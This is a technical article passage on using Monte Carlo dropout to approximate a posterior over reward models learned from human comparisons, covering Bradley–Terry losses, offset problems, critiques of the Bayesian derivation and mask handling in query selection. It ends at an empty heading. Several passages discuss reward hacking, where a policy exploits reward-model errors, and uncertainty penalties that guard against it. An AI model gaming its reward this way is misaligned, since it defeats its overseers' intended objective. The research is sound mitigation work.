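# Monte Carlo dropout as an approximate posterior over reward functions in preference learning

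## Learning a reward function from comparisons, and why its uncertainty matters

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's output is, with little computation. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, runs the network several times on the same input, and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. In preference learning, researchers apply the method to reward models, which learn to score behaviours or texts from people's choices between pairs of them. Each run gives a slightly different reward function, and researchers use the collection to approximate a probability distribution over what the person wants. Whether this approximation is justified is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns how a reward model learns from choices.

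### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, a number that a reward function assigns to each step of its behaviour. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. They watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. One network learned a reward function from these choices while another, the policy, learned behaviour that earned as much of the predicted reward as possible. After 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the Hopper could repeatedly backflip and land upright.

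This is preference-based reinforcement learning. The person answering is called the teacher, each question is a query, and a pair with its answer is a comparison.

The same method works for text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Given the post and one summary, the reward model learned to predict the log odds that this summary was the better one. Reinforcement learning then tuned a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

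Both systems rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices. Let A and B be two trajectory segments, meaning short stretches of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, and let $R(A)$ be the sum of the rewards along A. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad R(A) = \sum_t r(o_t^A, a_t^A),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal totals make the choice a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

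For text there is usually nothing to sum, because the reward model scores a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in one go:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the observed choices probable. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the other, the cross-entropy loss over $n$ comparisons is

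$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair that the model ranks correctly by a margin of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, while one it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3.05. For segments, $R$ replaces $r$.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no mistakes when one item is far better, but human teachers still occasionally choose the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, multiplies the reward by a "rationality constant". At zero the teacher answers at random, and as the constant grows the teacher becomes perfectly consistent. A fitted reward model cannot separate this constant from the scale of its own scores, so a wide gap between two scores may reflect a strong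 preference or just a very consistent teacher.

### What comparisons leave open

These formulas depend only on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the total for each $k$-step segment by $kc$. The difference, the predicted probability and the loss therefore stay the same, so no number of comparisons is enough to determine $c$.

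In the Hopper's case, comparisons leave one additive constant undetermined. For text, they leave one undetermined for each prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. If $r(x,y)$ fits the data, then $r(x,y) + C(x)$ fits exactly as well for any function $C$ of the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that such a shift preserves every ranking within a prompt but can change which responses score highest when someone pools scores across prompts.

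The additive constant is harmless when a single reward model chooses among answers to one prompt, but it causes problems when the spread of several models' scores is used to measure uncertainty. Suppose one model scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. Both imply the same 88 per cent preference for the first answer, so comparing the answers can't distinguish the models, even though the sample variance of the first answer's score is 8.

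In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) measured how large the effect can be. They trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings, then used them to score the four datasets of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Dataset | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the score difference |
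|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the models' errors on the two responses were independent, the right-hand column would be roughly double the left. It is smaller than that in every row, and close to zero on the reasoning data. Someone looking only at the raw spread there would conclude that the ten models disagreed strongly, when they gave almost identical estimates of how much better one response was than the other.

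There are several known ways to handle the arbitrary offset $C(x)$. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observe that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different $C(x)$. They add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the average of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same term in its ensemble of small scoring networks and notes that practitioners often overlook it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each network's output to zero mean and a fixed standard deviation, which is enough when only one constant is free. Measuring the spread of score differences avoids the problem, because the offset cancels.

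### The reward posterior

Even with the constant pinned down, a finite set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions. Bayes' rule gives each of them a weight. Start from a prior $P(\theta)$ over the network's weights, typically a Gaussian centred on zero, and multiply it by the Bradley–Terry probability of every label in the dataset $D$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(\theta)\,\prod_i \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)}{\int P(\theta')\,\prod_i \sigma\big(r_{\theta'}(x_i,y_i^+) - r_{\theta'}(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\,d\theta'}.$$

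Each $\theta$ defines a reward function, so this distribution over weights is also a distribution over reward functions, called the reward posterior. To predict a new comparison, one averages the Bradley–Terry probability over this posterior. Ordinary training instead finds a single $\theta$. Minimising the cross-entropy loss gives the maximum-likelihood weights, and adding the usual penalty on large weights gives the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. Neither estimate shows how spread out the posterior is, which is needed to estimate uncertainty.

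The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator integrates over every possible setting of the weights. A language model has billions of weights, and the integrand passes them through a nonlinear network and then a logistic function, so the integral has no closed form. Even when one method in *RewardUQ* freezes the language model and treats only a final linear layer as uncertain, it still needs the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature around the posterior's peak. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the member that best approximates the true posterior.

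Comparisons carry no information about the free constant $C(x)$, so the posterior stays about as wide as the prior in that direction. Even an exact posterior would therefore have some spread in raw scores that more labels could not remove.

### Ignorance and noise

A prediction near 50 per cent can arise in two very different ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more comparisons would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, and it remains however many comparisons one collects. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, separates them. Let $X$ be a pair and $Y$ its label:

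$$H(Y \mid X, D) = \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid X, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}\big[H(Y \mid X, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The last term is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the reward function exactly. The mutual information $I$ is the difference between the two, and it equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function from observing the label.

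Suppose every reward function in the posterior gives A a 50 per cent chance of beating B. The total uncertainty about which one the teacher will prefer is one bit, all of it aleatoric, so the teacher's answer would not help distinguish between the functions. Now suppose half the functions put A's chance at 99 per cent and the other half at 1 per cent. The average chance and total uncertainty are the same, but about 0.92 of the one bit is now epistemic, because each function gives a nearly certain prediction and the two groups' predictions are opposite. One answer from the teacher would almost rule out one of the groups.

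*RewardUQ* explains that the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed reward function behind the choices. All aleatoric uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the labels, and uncertainty about the reward function is purely epistemic. Other modelling choices are possible. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the network's internal representation of a response random to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and makes the last layer's weights random to capture epistemic uncertainty.

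Actual labels are messier than either scheme assumes. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), who trained a robot arm to fold shorts and set a table in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, note that when one attempt is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which the teacher should prefer overall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that annotators often differ, and that an algorithm often chooses which pairs they compare based on earlier answers. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for none of this, and noise that it cannot represent may distort the estimated reward.

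### What the posterior is for

The oldest use of this uncertainty is to save the teacher's time. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and sent the teacher those for which the predicted winner varied most across several trained reward models. They described this method as crude, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Another criterion for choosing pairs is information gain, the mutual information above.

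A second use of the uncertainty is to guard against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Banerjee and colleagues give an example with three options, where the worst option has the noisiest estimate and happens to look best. Over 1,000 simulated draws of the estimates, a policy that ignored the noise did worse than uniform random choice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for a policy that took the variances into account.

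A common remedy subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule from a worst-case argument in which an adversary can replace the reward distribution with a less favourable one. The adversary minimises the expected reward plus a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of divergence from the original distribution. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the minimum is $\mu - s^2/(2\kappa)$. The paper stresses that subtracting the variance term helps only if $s^2$ tracks epistemic uncertainty. If $s^2$ mostly reflects arbitrary offsets, the rule lowers the scores of responses for no reason.

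To encourage exploration, an agent can receive a bonus for uncertain rewards instead of a penalty. It then seeks out behaviour that the comparisons do not yet cover, which gives the teacher something new to judge.

### Ensembles and dropout

Researchers usually approximate the posterior with an ensemble. They train several reward models from different random starts, sometimes on different resamplings of the comparisons, and use the differences between the models as the uncertainty estimate. Christiano and colleagues used three models. Ensembles are simple and often work, but small ones measure variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the relative error on the variance is about 71 per cent with five members. The members are also not fully independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language reward models differing only in the random seed of their final training stage were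 less robust as an ensemble than models pretrained separately, and that even the separately pretrained models shared some errors, such as overrating formulaic answers. Separate pretraining also takes a great deal of compute, so many researchers train only small scoring heads on top of one shared language model.

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. At each training step, the algorithm switches off each unit in a layer with probability $p$, the dropout rate, and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the layer's expected output the same. The random pattern of missing units is called the dropout mask, and a new one is drawn at each step. Since any unit may be missing, the network can't rely on one particular combination of units, and it fits the quirks of individual comparisons less closely. At prediction time, every unit is usually switched back on, so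 the network gives one score with no spread. Christiano and colleagues used dropout this way in some of their tasks and took their uncertainty from the ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout changes only the prediction step. It continues to apply random masks, each of which turns the same trained network into a different reward function. The argument for this is that training with dropout is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

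## How dropout training is read as approximate Bayesian inference

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued that training a network with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) already fits an approximate posterior. If they are right, each run of Monte Carlo dropout draws a sample from that posterior. They presented the result as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. In a longer appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) added that the same steps give approximate inference in a Bayesian neural network, an ordinary network with a prior on its weights. This version is simpler, and it approximates the reward posterior described above.

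### From the posterior to the dropout loss

The argument starts with a prior in which each weight independently follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $1/\ell^2$, where $\ell$ is the prior length scale. A small $\ell$ permits large weights, and therefore reward functions that change quickly between similar inputs.

Since the exact posterior is out of reach, a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ has to stand in for it. Let $W_j$ be the weight matrix of layer $j$, whose column $k$ multiplies the output of unit $k$ in the layer below. Gal and Ghahramani chose

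$$W_j = M_j\,\mathrm{diag}(z_j), \qquad z_{jk} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p).$$

The matrix $M_j$ holds the values that training adjusts. Each $z_{jk}$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 with probability $p$. A zero wipes out the whole column, which has the same effect as switching off unit $k$. One draw from $q$ is therefore one dropout mask applied to one set of trained weights. (Gal and Ghahramani write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formulas have $p$ where these have $1-p$.)

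Variational inference brings $q$ close to the posterior by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(\theta) - \log P(\theta \mid D)$ over draws from $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The posterior inside it is intractable, but Bayes' rule rearranges to

$$\log P(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log P(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)}_{\text{variational lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(\theta \mid D)\big).$$

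The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the last term by the same amount. The bound contains only the likelihood and the prior, which both have known formulas.

Its first term averages the log-likelihood over every possible mask. A network with 1,000 droppable units has $2^{1000}$ masks, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate the average by drawing one fresh mask for each training example. Ordinary dropout training computes exactly the same estimate. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, so it can be used for stochastic gradient descent.

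The second term, the divergence from the prior, takes more work. In the appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point in $q$ with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation $s$. A column of $K$ weights then has a mixture distribution, centred on its trained value $m$ with probability $1-p$ and on zero with probability $p$. The divergence between such a mixture and a Gaussian has no closed form, but when the two centres lie far apart compared with $s$ it is approximately

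$$\frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2}\lVert m\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{2}\big(\ell^2 s^2 - \log(\ell^2 s^2) - 1\big) - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a single on-off choice. Only the first part depends on the trained weights, and it is proportional to their squared size. With the rate and $s$ held fixed, the rest is constant and has no effect on the gradient, so minimising the divergence amounts to weight decay.

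### The same argument with Bradley–Terry

Gal and Ghahramani worked through regression first and then classification, where a softmax turns the network's outputs into class probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model is a softmax with two classes, "A wins" and "B wins", whose inputs are the two rewards. It fits into the derivation without further approximation, because the steps require only that the likelihood multiply across examples once the weights are known. Substituting it and dividing by the number of comparisons $n$ gives the loss

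$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_{\hat\theta_i}(x_i,y_i^+) - r_{\hat\theta_i}(x_i,y_i^-)\big) + \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2n}\sum_j \lVert M_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the set of weights left by the mask for comparison $i$. The "example" here is a whole comparison, so both items must share a mask.

The training loss takes the average over masks outside the logarithm, which determines how the data affect the spread across masks. Suppose half the masks rank a training pair correctly by a margin of 3 and the other half rank it wrongly by the same margin. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives 50 per cent, which would mean a loss of 0.69. The training loss instead averages their separate losses, 0.05 and 3.05, which gives 1.55. Training therefore pushes the masks towards agreement on the training pairs, and any uncertainty that dropout shows on new pairs depends on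 that agreement failing to carry over.

Regression has a separate parameter, the precision $\tau$, for how little noise the observations contain. Gal and Ghahramani set it to 1 for classification. Preference learning has no separate noise parameter, so the scale of the rewards reflects how consistent the teacher is. A very consistent teacher needs larger weights and a smaller prior length-scale $\ell$.

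### How much weight decay the argument requires

Matching this loss to the usual one, with its penalty $\lambda \sum_j \lVert M_j\rVert^2$, fixes the strength of the weight decay:

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2n}, \qquad\text{or for regression}\qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,\ell^2}{2n\tau}.$$

With $\ell = 1$ and a dropout rate of 0.1, $\lambda$ should be 0.0005 for the Hopper's 900 comparisons and 0.000005 for 90,000. The prior stays the same as comparisons are added, so its share of the average loss has to fall.

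The usual rescaling by $1/(1-p)$ changes the constant because it makes the stored weights smaller than those in $M_j$. The factor $1-p$ then moves to the denominator, as in the code that Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) published with *Concrete Dropout*. At a rate of 0.5, this quadruples the required decay. The constant also depends on the network's width. The original derivation divides each layer's output by the square root of the number of units feeding it, but ordinary networks do not. To compensate, the prior variance must be divided by the number of incoming units, so a layer fed by 100 units needs 100 times the decay. Using a single value of $\lambda$ for every layer therefore implies a different prior for each width.

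Suppose someone keeps $\lambda$ at 0.01 as the number of comparisons grows. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the implied prior variance falls from 0.05 at 900 comparisons to 0.0005 at 90,000, so the supposed prior tightens as the data grow. Equivalently, with $\ell$ fixed at 1, the loss gives the data the weight of only 45 comparisons, whatever the true number. Either way, the result no longer approximates the posterior for the stated prior and the full dataset.

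Gal and Ghahramani followed the relation in their regression experiments. They set $\ell$ to 0.01 for most datasets, tuned $\tau$ on held-out data and derived the weight decay from those values. According to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), most later applications set the dropout rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or search over a grid of values. More recently, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) searched jointly over the rate and the decay and kept the pair with the highest accuracy, a rate of 12.5 per cent and a decay of 0.01. This is a sensible way to get an accurate classifier, but it doesn't tie the decay to the amount of data.

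The derivation also requires dropout before every weight layer. Without it, a layer's weights are only a point estimate. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledged that people rarely apply dropout so widely, because standard dropout in some positions, such as after convolutions, seemed to hurt performance. They used it only before the last layer in their own test on handwritten digits. Likewise, dropout only in a reward model's scoring head captures uncertainty about the head but not about the language model underneath.

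### What the dropout distribution can express

A mask removes all of a unit's outgoing weights together, so $q$ can represent strong correlations between them, but it is otherwise inflexible. With the usual rescaling, a weight with trained value $m$ can only be 0 or $m/(1-p)$. Its mean is $m$ and its standard deviation is $|m|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is $|m|/3$ at a dropout rate of 0.1 and $|m|$ at 0.5.

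A linear scoring head on top of a frozen language model makes the consequences easy to see. Let the reward be a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi_k$, with trained weights $m_k$. For one shared mask,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(A) - r(B)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k m_k^2\,\big(\phi_k(A) - \phi_k(B)\big)^2.$$

Suppose one feature measures length, and the comparisons leave it unclear whether the teacher likes or dislikes long answers. The exact posterior for its weight would cover both positive and negative values, but dropout can only switch the weight off or keep its trained sign. Now suppose another feature records the language of the response, and the two responses in every training pair were in the same language. The comparisons then contain no information about that feature's weight, so it is as uncertain under the exact posterior as under the prior. In dropout training, however, weight decay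 shrinks the weight towards zero because the likelihood does not depend on it. Its contribution to the variance shrinks too, so dropout adds almost no uncertainty for the difference in language when an English answer is compared with a French one.

Deep networks are less limited, because different masks can remove units that push the score in opposite directions, and the features also change from mask to mask. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested how they extrapolated. The spread of their predictions widened away from the data with rectified linear units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose output levels off. The shape of the uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the nonlinearity, much as a Gaussian process depends on its covariance function.

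The dropout rate sets the width for given weights, but training can partly offset it. In the same experiment, tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different levels of uncertainty but ended with almost the same level. Gal and Ghahramani took this as a sign that both were converging to the Gaussian process they approximate. Gal and colleagues later pointed out that, at a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and small weights may fit the data badly. They called this a degeneracy and proposed learning the rate instead.

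### Point masses and a Gaussian prior

A review titled *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with dropout and a squared-weight penalty as "proper variational inference at no extra cost". The word "proper" is hard to defend because of the narrow Gaussians. Actual dropout uses exact zeros and exact trained values, so $s = 0$. As $s$ approaches zero, the term $-\log(\ell^2 s^2)$ grows without limit and the divergence becomes infinite.

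Gal and Ghahramani answered this problem by appealing to the finite precision of computers. They set $s$ to $10^{-33}$, which makes $\log s$ a constant of about −76. The noise is then negligible in practice, and the constant does not change which weights are best. But the constant makes the bound useless as an estimate of $\log P(D)$, because a single column of 100 weights loosens it by about 7,600.

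Ghahramani, who co-wrote the original argument, also helped put the objection more strictly in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018). The divergence of $q$ from a prior is defined only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set of weights that has zero probability under the prior. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while dropout's $q$ puts all its probability on such a set. The divergence is therefore undefined whatever values the trained weights take, so strictly speaking it cannot be minimised.

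The same paper also repairs much of the damage. There were already two proposed fixes. One adds a little Gaussian noise to $q$, as above, and the other, from Gal's doctoral thesis, moves both the prior and $q$ onto a shared grid of points. Hron and colleagues proved that as the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, both versions approach the same limit once one subtracts a constant that goes to infinity but does not depend on $q$:

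$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right].$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the probability of the point $\theta$, and $P(\theta)$ is the prior density at that point. They named this quantity the quasi-KL divergence. For dropout it equals the weight-decay penalty plus constants, so its gradients are the ones Gal and Ghahramani had already been using.

When the quasi-KL divergence replaces the KL divergence, the training objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log P(D)$. People who use variational inference often choose a prior by maximising the bound, but maximising this objective could favour whichever prior happens to suit dropout's restricted family of distributions. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why researchers usually have to find the prior's settings by grid search on validation data. They also leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL divergence gives a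 good approximation to the posterior. Their one worked example is encouraging but concerns a different family. When they approximated a full Gaussian with one confined to fewer dimensions, the best solution kept the directions of greatest variance, with the right variance in each.

One can also keep $s$ small but positive and prove the bound directly. *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021) does something similar for the divergence between two dropout posteriors. It adds a variable that records whether each column is on or off, which can only increase the divergence, and the enlarged divergence has an exact formula. The same step shows that the divergence between $q$ and the Gaussian prior is at most the earlier expression without $-H(p)$. This holds for columns of any length and doesn't need Gal and Ghahramani's assumptions that the columns are long and their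 centres normally distributed. For any positive $s$, dropout with a small amount of Gaussian noise therefore maximises a valid lower bound.

But if $s$ is part of the approximation, there is no good reason to hold it near zero. A larger $s$ improves the logarithmic term of the bound that training is supposed to maximise, so optimising $s$ would widen the Gaussians until the extra noise began to harm the fit. An $s$ of $10^{-33}$ is therefore a very poor choice for maximising the bound. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that Monte Carlo dropout optimises only the trained weights and leaves $s$ and the dropout rate at values the user has chosen.

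Some criticism concerns a different method, Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by continuous noise instead of switching them off. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), an earlier paper by Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, calls the Bayesian interpretation of Gaussian dropout technically flawed, mainly because its prior, proportional to $1/|w|$, has infinite total mass and generally makes the posterior impossible to normalise. On-off dropout with a Gaussian prior does not have that problem.

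### Whether the result is a posterior

Even with a well-defined objective, the best available $q$ may be a bad approximation. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it essentially is not. They built a regression problem with ten weights, Gaussian noise of known size and a single Gaussian as the exact posterior. Dropout on these weights gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible functions. None of them was the true function, so the dropout posterior gave the truth zero probability, and the divergence of the exact posterior from the dropout posterior was infinite. The same divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for the Gaussian approximations they tried.

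The infinite score is less damaging than it looks, because any finite collection of functions would get it, including an ensemble or even 1,024 perfect draws from the exact posterior. Unlike perfect draws, however, dropout's 1,024 points are not spread to match the posterior. They sit at the trained weight vector and at copies of it with some coordinates set to zero, so that one vector determines their positions, whatever the shape of the posterior. Dropout therefore produces many separate peaks when the true posterior has one, and it cannot place its peaks correctly when the true posterior has two. Gal and Ghahramani had described their $q$ as highly multimodal, and Le Folgoc and colleagues regard that multimodality as an artefact of the design.

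In another interpretation, dropout changes the model itself. Each weight is the product of a trained value and an on-off variable, which is off with probability $p$ under the prior. Monte Carlo dropout finds a single best estimate of the trained values and then samples the on-off variables from their prior, so the data never change the probability of a mask, meaning one setting of all these variables. If the comparisons showed that one unit was indispensable for predicting the teacher's choices, masks drawn from the exact posterior would almost always keep it, but Monte Carlo dropout would still drop it with probability $p$.

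This interpretation avoids the undefined divergence because only the on-off variables are random and their approximate distribution is the same as their prior. The average log-likelihood over masks is then a true lower bound on the log-likelihood of the trained values. Hron and colleagues similarly observe that in Gaussian dropout, treating only the noise as random gives valid inference but leaves the weights without a prior to regularize them. One can add weight decay as an ordinary penalty. The mathematics is sound, but the "posterior" over masks does not depend on the comparisons, which affect the spread of predicted rewards only through the trained weights.

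### What remains of the argument

The dropout loss still corresponds to a variational objective. Sampling one mask per comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the expected log-likelihood, and weight decay has the right gradient for either the quasi-KL divergence or the version with a little noise. Averaging over masks is also a correct way to compute predictions under $q$. But $q$ may still be far from the reward posterior, because dropout's variational family is narrow and the user usually picks the dropout rate in advance.

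Whether the approximation is good enough therefore has to be tested. Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, and dropout had the highest average log-likelihood on held-out data in all ten. On Boston house prices it scored −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90 for the others. Log-likelihood depends on both the accuracy of the mean predictions and the calibration of the uncertainty, and here it also includes a noise level tuned on validation data, so it doesn't measure the quality of the spread in dropout's predictions alone. The same network without dropout scored −2.59, which suggests that dropout helped, though perhaps partly by reducing overfitting.

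The scale of the uncertainty has even weaker support. Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated, because it inherits its scale from the assumed Gaussian process. They recommend judging each value against others from the same model. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most inputs give between 0.2 and 2, but low if most give between 10 and 15. A method that only ranks candidate queries by uncertainty can work with relative values, but one that subtracts a multiple of the variance from a reward also depends on the size of the variance.

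## Sampling reward functions with dropout and choosing which comparisons to ask for

To choose a query with dropout, one draws several masks, computes each candidate item's reward under every mask, and asks the teacher about a pair on which the results disagree. The arithmetic is simplest when dropout acts only on the reward model's last layer.

### Each mask gives a linear reward

The layers below the last one turn a state $s$ into a list of learned features $\phi_1(s), \dots, \phi_K(s)$. The last layer multiplies each feature by a trained weight $m_k$ and adds the results. Let $z_k$ be 0 if the mask switches feature $k$ off and 1 if it leaves it on. With the usual rescaling, the sampled reward is

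$$r_z(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{z_k}{1-p}\, m_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

The mask doesn't affect the features, so every mask gives a linear function of the same features, and there are $2^K$ such functions. Adding up the rewards along a segment A gives

$$R_z(A) = \sum_{k} \frac{z_k}{1-p}\, a_k, \qquad a_k = m_k \sum_{s \in A} \phi_k(s).$$

Here $a_k$ is the amount that feature $k$ contributes to A's total in the full network, and $b_k$ is the amount it contributes to B's. A text response has no frames to add up, so each feature's contribution is its weight times its value.

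*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this linearity to sample quickly. Its method, Bayesian REX, learns rewards for Atari games from ranked demonstrations. It freezes a network with 64 features, adds up the features over each demonstration once, and stores the sums. It then samples last-layer weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Drawing 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop. Dropout can use the same shortcut, because each segment needs only one pass through the lower layers and each further mask takes $K$ multiplications. Dropout samples are more restricted than MCMC samples, because a mask can only remove a weight, while MCMC can move it to any value.

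Subtracting the two totals gives

$$R_z(A) - R_z(B) = \sum_k \frac{z_k}{1-p}\,(a_k - b_k).$$

Each $z_k$ has variance $p(1-p)$. Dividing $z_k$ by $1-p$ divides its variance by $(1-p)^2$, which leaves $p/(1-p)$. The mask switches each feature independently, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[R_z(A) - R_z(B)\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k (a_k - b_k)^2.$$

This extends the earlier formula for a linear scoring head from single responses to whole segments. A feature that contributes equally to both items cancels, whatever its size.

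For example, a network might have three features and a dropout rate of 0.5. The features contribute (4, 1, 2) to A and (1, 3, 1) to B, so the full network gives A 7 and B 5. At this dropout rate, the eight masks are equally likely, and rescaling doubles the contributions of the features that remain.

| Features left on | Total for A | Total for B | Difference | Probability that the teacher prefers A |
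|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

The differences average 2, which matches the full network's difference. The contributions differ by 3, −2 and 1, so the formula gives a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the eight values in the table have the same variance.

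### One mask for every frame and both items

The calculation above uses the same mask for A and B. With a separate mask for each, the two totals vary independently and the variance becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k (a_k^2 + b_k^2),$$

which is 32 in the example. The extra 18 comes from reward that the two items have in common. The mistake is plainest when A is compared with itself. A shared mask always gives a difference of 0, while separate masks give a variance of 42 and make the pair look like an excellent query. Separate masks also bring back the problem of arbitrary offsets, because an offset cancels only when one reward function scores both items.

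Drawing a new mask for every frame makes the variance too small. Suppose the contributions in the example are spread evenly over 25 frames, the length of the Atari clips that Christiano and colleagues used. If every frame of each clip has its own mask, the random errors average out over the clip and the variance falls from 32 to 32/25, or 1.28, when it should be 14. No single reward function produced either clip's total, so the result also isn't a sample from any distribution over reward functions.

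Brown and colleagues avoided both errors in the Monte Carlo dropout baseline they built to compare with Bayesian REX. For each training pair, they drew one mask for the last layer and kept it fixed over every frame of both demonstrations. After training, they drew 50 masks at a dropout rate of 0.5 and applied each one to 100 runs of every policy they evaluated. This gave a distribution over each policy's total reward.

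A programmer has to arrange this deliberately, because ordinary dropout layers draw separate random zeros for every row of a batch, and reward-learning code often treats each frame as a row. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, recommend batching all the states of one or more trajectories this way to speed up the search for queries. With dropout only on the last layer, the simplest safeguard is to compute the features first and then multiply them by a stored list of masked weights. If earlier layers also use dropout, the code must store and reuse their masks, and the variance formula no longer applies.

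### Counting votes

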